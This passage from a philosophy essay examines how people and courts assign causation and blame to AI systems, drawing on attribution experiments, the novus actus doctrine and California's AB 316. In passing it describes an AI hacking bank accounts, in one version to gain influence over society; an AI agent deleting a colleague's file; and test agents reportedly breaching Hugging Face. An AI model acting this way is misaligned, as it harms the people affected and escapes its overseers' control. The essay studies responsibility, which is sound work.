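Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, put an AI system in a similar chain. A user asks the system to make money, and it does so by hacking into people's bank accounts. In their first study, 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 out of 100 and the user 42.2 (*d* = 0.78). The second study had about 160 participants and varied who chose the goal of making money and who chose the hacking. Each participant read one version, with these average ratings:

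| | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chooses goal, AI chooses means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the user specified everything, people mostly traced the theft back to the user, even though the AI carried it out. The reverse happened with Adam and Ben. Carro and Lagnado suggest that a human can depart from instructions, whereas people may have seen the AI as a tool under someone's control.

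In the last version, the AI also chose the goal, seeking money to increase its influence over society, but its ratings were about the same as when the user had asked for the money. The argument from design depends on who supplied the goal, while these participants seem to have cared more about who chose the means. But hacking was the wrongful part of the story, so they may have been looking for whoever introduced the wrongdoing rather than whoever started the action. When participants in the first study explained their ratings in their own words, 26 per cent of responses mentioned intention or foresight, 20 per cent autonomy, and 18 per cent the breaking of a norm.

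Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave instructions to a person. Participants consistently judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. So they were more willing to stop tracing the chain of causes at a person than at an AI in the same position.

In a further experiment, the story included the AI's developer, and participants rated the developer as highly causal although it was far back in the chain. Including the developer lowered the user's rating but not the AI's. Because the researchers had put the developer in the story and asked about it, the result does not show that people would trace the causes back to a developer unprompted. Another experiment divided the AI into a language model and a component that let it act, and people judged the second component to be more of a cause.

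Other studies disagree about how people divide responsibility between humans and machines. Carro and Lagnado report that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers and gave fairly similar ratings to humans and AI systems in healthcare. In a story about farming, they blamed a robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which something morally bad happened while a person was working with a partner. Participants held the person more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another human.

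Whether people trace responsibility beyond the machine to the people behind it may also depend on whether researchers ask who did wrong or who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study with stories based on real AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another study, people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines had caused, and expected developers to pay more.

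### Robots that seem human

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall asked about sources more directly in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, a chapter in a book edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims. They had American students imagine either robots that look, talk and act just like people or, for comparison, real people doing the same things. In the first experiment, 324 participants, after exclusions, rated how far they agreed, for example, that what the robots do is up to them.

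The students attributed much less free will to the robots than to the people. The reported statistics imply a difference of roughly one and a half standard deviations. But the robots' average scores were near the middle of the scale, so the students were probably unsure whether the robots had free will, rather than convinced they had none.

Some students read that the robots learned from experience, and others that programmers had put in everything the robots needed to know. This made no detectable difference to how much free will or responsibility the students attributed to the robots. Dretske and Butlin would have expected it to matter, because they think learning is what lets a system act for itself. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that the students may have pictured the robots as fully programmed even when the story said they learned. Some of the statements compared the robots with their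 programmers, but the researchers combined those answers with others into a single score, so the score does not show how the students divided control between robots and programmers.

In the second experiment, some of the 278 students read that the robots were conscious, and others read that the robots only appeared to be. The students attributed slightly more free will to the conscious robots, though the difference was only just statistically significant, and did not hold those robots more responsible. The effect on free will seemed to depend on whether the students thought the robots could feel emotions.

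Nahmias and colleagues think this makes sense. They argue that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, and that a free agent has to care how its choices turn out. People who hold the moderate version of the source view can therefore also exclude the thermostat because it feels nothing. This test and Barandiaran's test of self-maintenance can give different results for the same machine, since a robot that had to find its own fuel might still feel nothing.

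### When a later act breaks the chain

Judges have to decide who is liable, so they need a rule for where to stop the chain of causes. As Cheung and colleagues explain, a defendant's act must be an operative and substantial cause of the harm. If another person's free, deliberate and informed act comes between the two, it can break the chain of causation, and the defendant is then not responsible for causing what followed. Lawyers call this a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "a new intervening act". Under this rule, the second man's petrol may relieve the man with the cigarette of responsibility for the larger fire, but the wind in Hart and Honoré's example does not.

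The rule is close to a source theory because it lets us trace causes through physical events and stop at a free act. But a judge can call the petrol-pouring free if the man knew what he was doing, meant to do it and did it voluntarily, without finding out whether the past and the laws of nature fixed it. He could meet those conditions in a deterministic world, so the rule requires only the moderate version of the source view. Steward could answer that judges assume people settle what they do. They may, but they don't need that assumption to apply the rule.

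However, an intervening act usually breaks the chain only if the first person could not reasonably have foreseen it. Someone who hires a killer can foresee the killing, so the employer is still responsible even though the killer chose freely. In a recent Texas case, a woman pleaded guilty to a murder-for-hire charge, and the boyfriend she had instructed was later convicted of the murder. Courts do not always apply the rule consistently, partly because it can be unclear whether an act was voluntary or informed.

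This limit is hard to explain if the rule is only about the source of an act. Suppose the man with the cigarette knows that a neighbour pours petrol on every fire he sees. The neighbour acts as freely as a stranger would have, and the act is just as much his own. His predictability changes how much the first man has to answer for, but not who poured the petrol. The rule therefore depends both on where an act comes from and on what someone else should have guarded against.

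### California's AB 316

A company whose AI system has harmed somebody might similarly argue that the system made its own choice, and that this choice broke the chain between the company and the harm. California passed Assembly Bill 316 to prevent this argument. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill became Chapter 672 of the state's 2025 statutes on 13 October 2025. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

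The law adds Section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which covers lawsuits between private parties but not criminal trials. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on these defences and evidence, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

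If the colleague sued over her deleted file in California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the AI agent had deleted it on its own initiative. It could still try to show that a failing disk had destroyed the file before the AI agent started, or that the colleague had been careless in storing her only copy in a temporary folder. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the command. This last argument is close to the forbidden one, since the reason nobody foresaw what a system would do is often that it chose its own means. Judges will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments.

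AB 316 does not imply that AI systems never originate anything, and a lawmaker could vote for it while believing that AI systems act in the fullest sense. The legislature's analysis describes AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office presents her bill as a way to ensure accountability when AI causes harm (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Baker Botts connects the bill with a principle it traces to IBM in 1979, that a computer cannot be accountable, so the people and organisations behind it have to be.

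If the machine is ruled out, it is still unclear which people will be blamed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to the AI and when they can't. Its concern about blame "leaking" to others resembles the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator gets more blame than they deserve. Someone who was only watching the AI agent might be in this position.

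People often name a machine as the doer without taking a position on whether it is an agent or merely a cause. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and the news agency AFP wrote that nearly 700 AI agents had coordinated it. Both descriptions name the agents as the doers, but reporters also write that a storm destroyed a village, so we cannot tell from the wording alone whether anyone took the agents to be sources of the attack.

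### Do people find agents or appoint them?

Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, argues that we ascribe agency rather than discover it "out there" in the world, and that when we ask whether something is an agent, we are interested in whether it is responsible for its actions. He concludes that we should worry less about metaphysical criteria and more about how artificial systems ought to fit into our lives, and that we should look at the human institutions around a system as well as its hardware. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, similarly reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. Tollon's claim concerns the purpose of calling something an agent, so it differs from the claim that agency is frame-dependent, which concerns the choice of variables.

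The experiments give Tollon some support. If people prefer human causes because society can control them, then calling someone the cause is partly a way of deciding where to intervene. Judgements of blame may also affect judgements of cause. Henne et al. (2021) note that the two were highly correlated in Lagnado and Channon's work, and describe theories in which reactions such as blame drive people's choice of causes.

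Rose (2017), in *Folk intuitions of actual causation*, thinks philosophers should reject ordinary intuitions about what caused what, because people are too ready to see someone behind an event to judge its source reliably. He opens with the anthropologist Margaret Mead's report that a Manus adult in Papua New Guinea would usually mutter "a spirit" if a stone fell suddenly in the brush nearby.

A realist about sources can grant that people make such mistakes. The mistake about the stone is as much an objection to Tollon as to anyone else, because it is a mistake only if there is a fact about whether a spirit moved the stone. Even if the whole village found it useful to blame the spirit, no spirit would have acted. Tollon could reply that such blame would do no good in the long run, since spirits don't change their behaviour. But then the usefulness of blame depends on what the blamed thing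 is like.

The same point applies to controllability. Warnings and fines work on people because people can take them into account, which is roughly what the moderate version requires of a source. If that is why people are useful targets for influence, then looking for what can be influenced may be a way of identifying real sources. This would not support the strict version, because a fine can deter someone even if his past fixed how he would respond to it.

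The correlation between cause and blame also doesn't show which judgement comes first. According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), observers "blame people, not physics", and have to establish that an agent caused a bad outcome before they can blame anyone for it. If so, we can't explain what an agent is by saying that agents are the things we blame. The two judgements can also differ. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's study chose both the goal and the means, people rated the AI clearly higher as a cause than for blame.

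Tollon has a stronger case if he is recommending a change of subject. We can decide who should insure an AI agent, or who should be able to switch it off, without knowing whether it is a source. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, shows how far one can go in this way. He defines responsibility for an outcome by three conditions:

- The system had control over its action.
- The action caused the outcome.
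- The system believed that it could have avoided responsibility for the outcome by doing something else.

Beckers works out the conditions about causes and beliefs in detail, but assumes that the system has control. For current AI systems, he counts an action as under the system's control if it results from the program running correctly.

By that standard, a chess program controls its moves and a clock in good repair would control its striking. The clock still wouldn't be responsible, because it has no beliefs about what else it could do. This definition of control may be enough for an engineer who wants a program to avoid causing harm. But it assumes an answer to the question of whether the program moved the piece or only passed on what its designers and opponent had set in motion.
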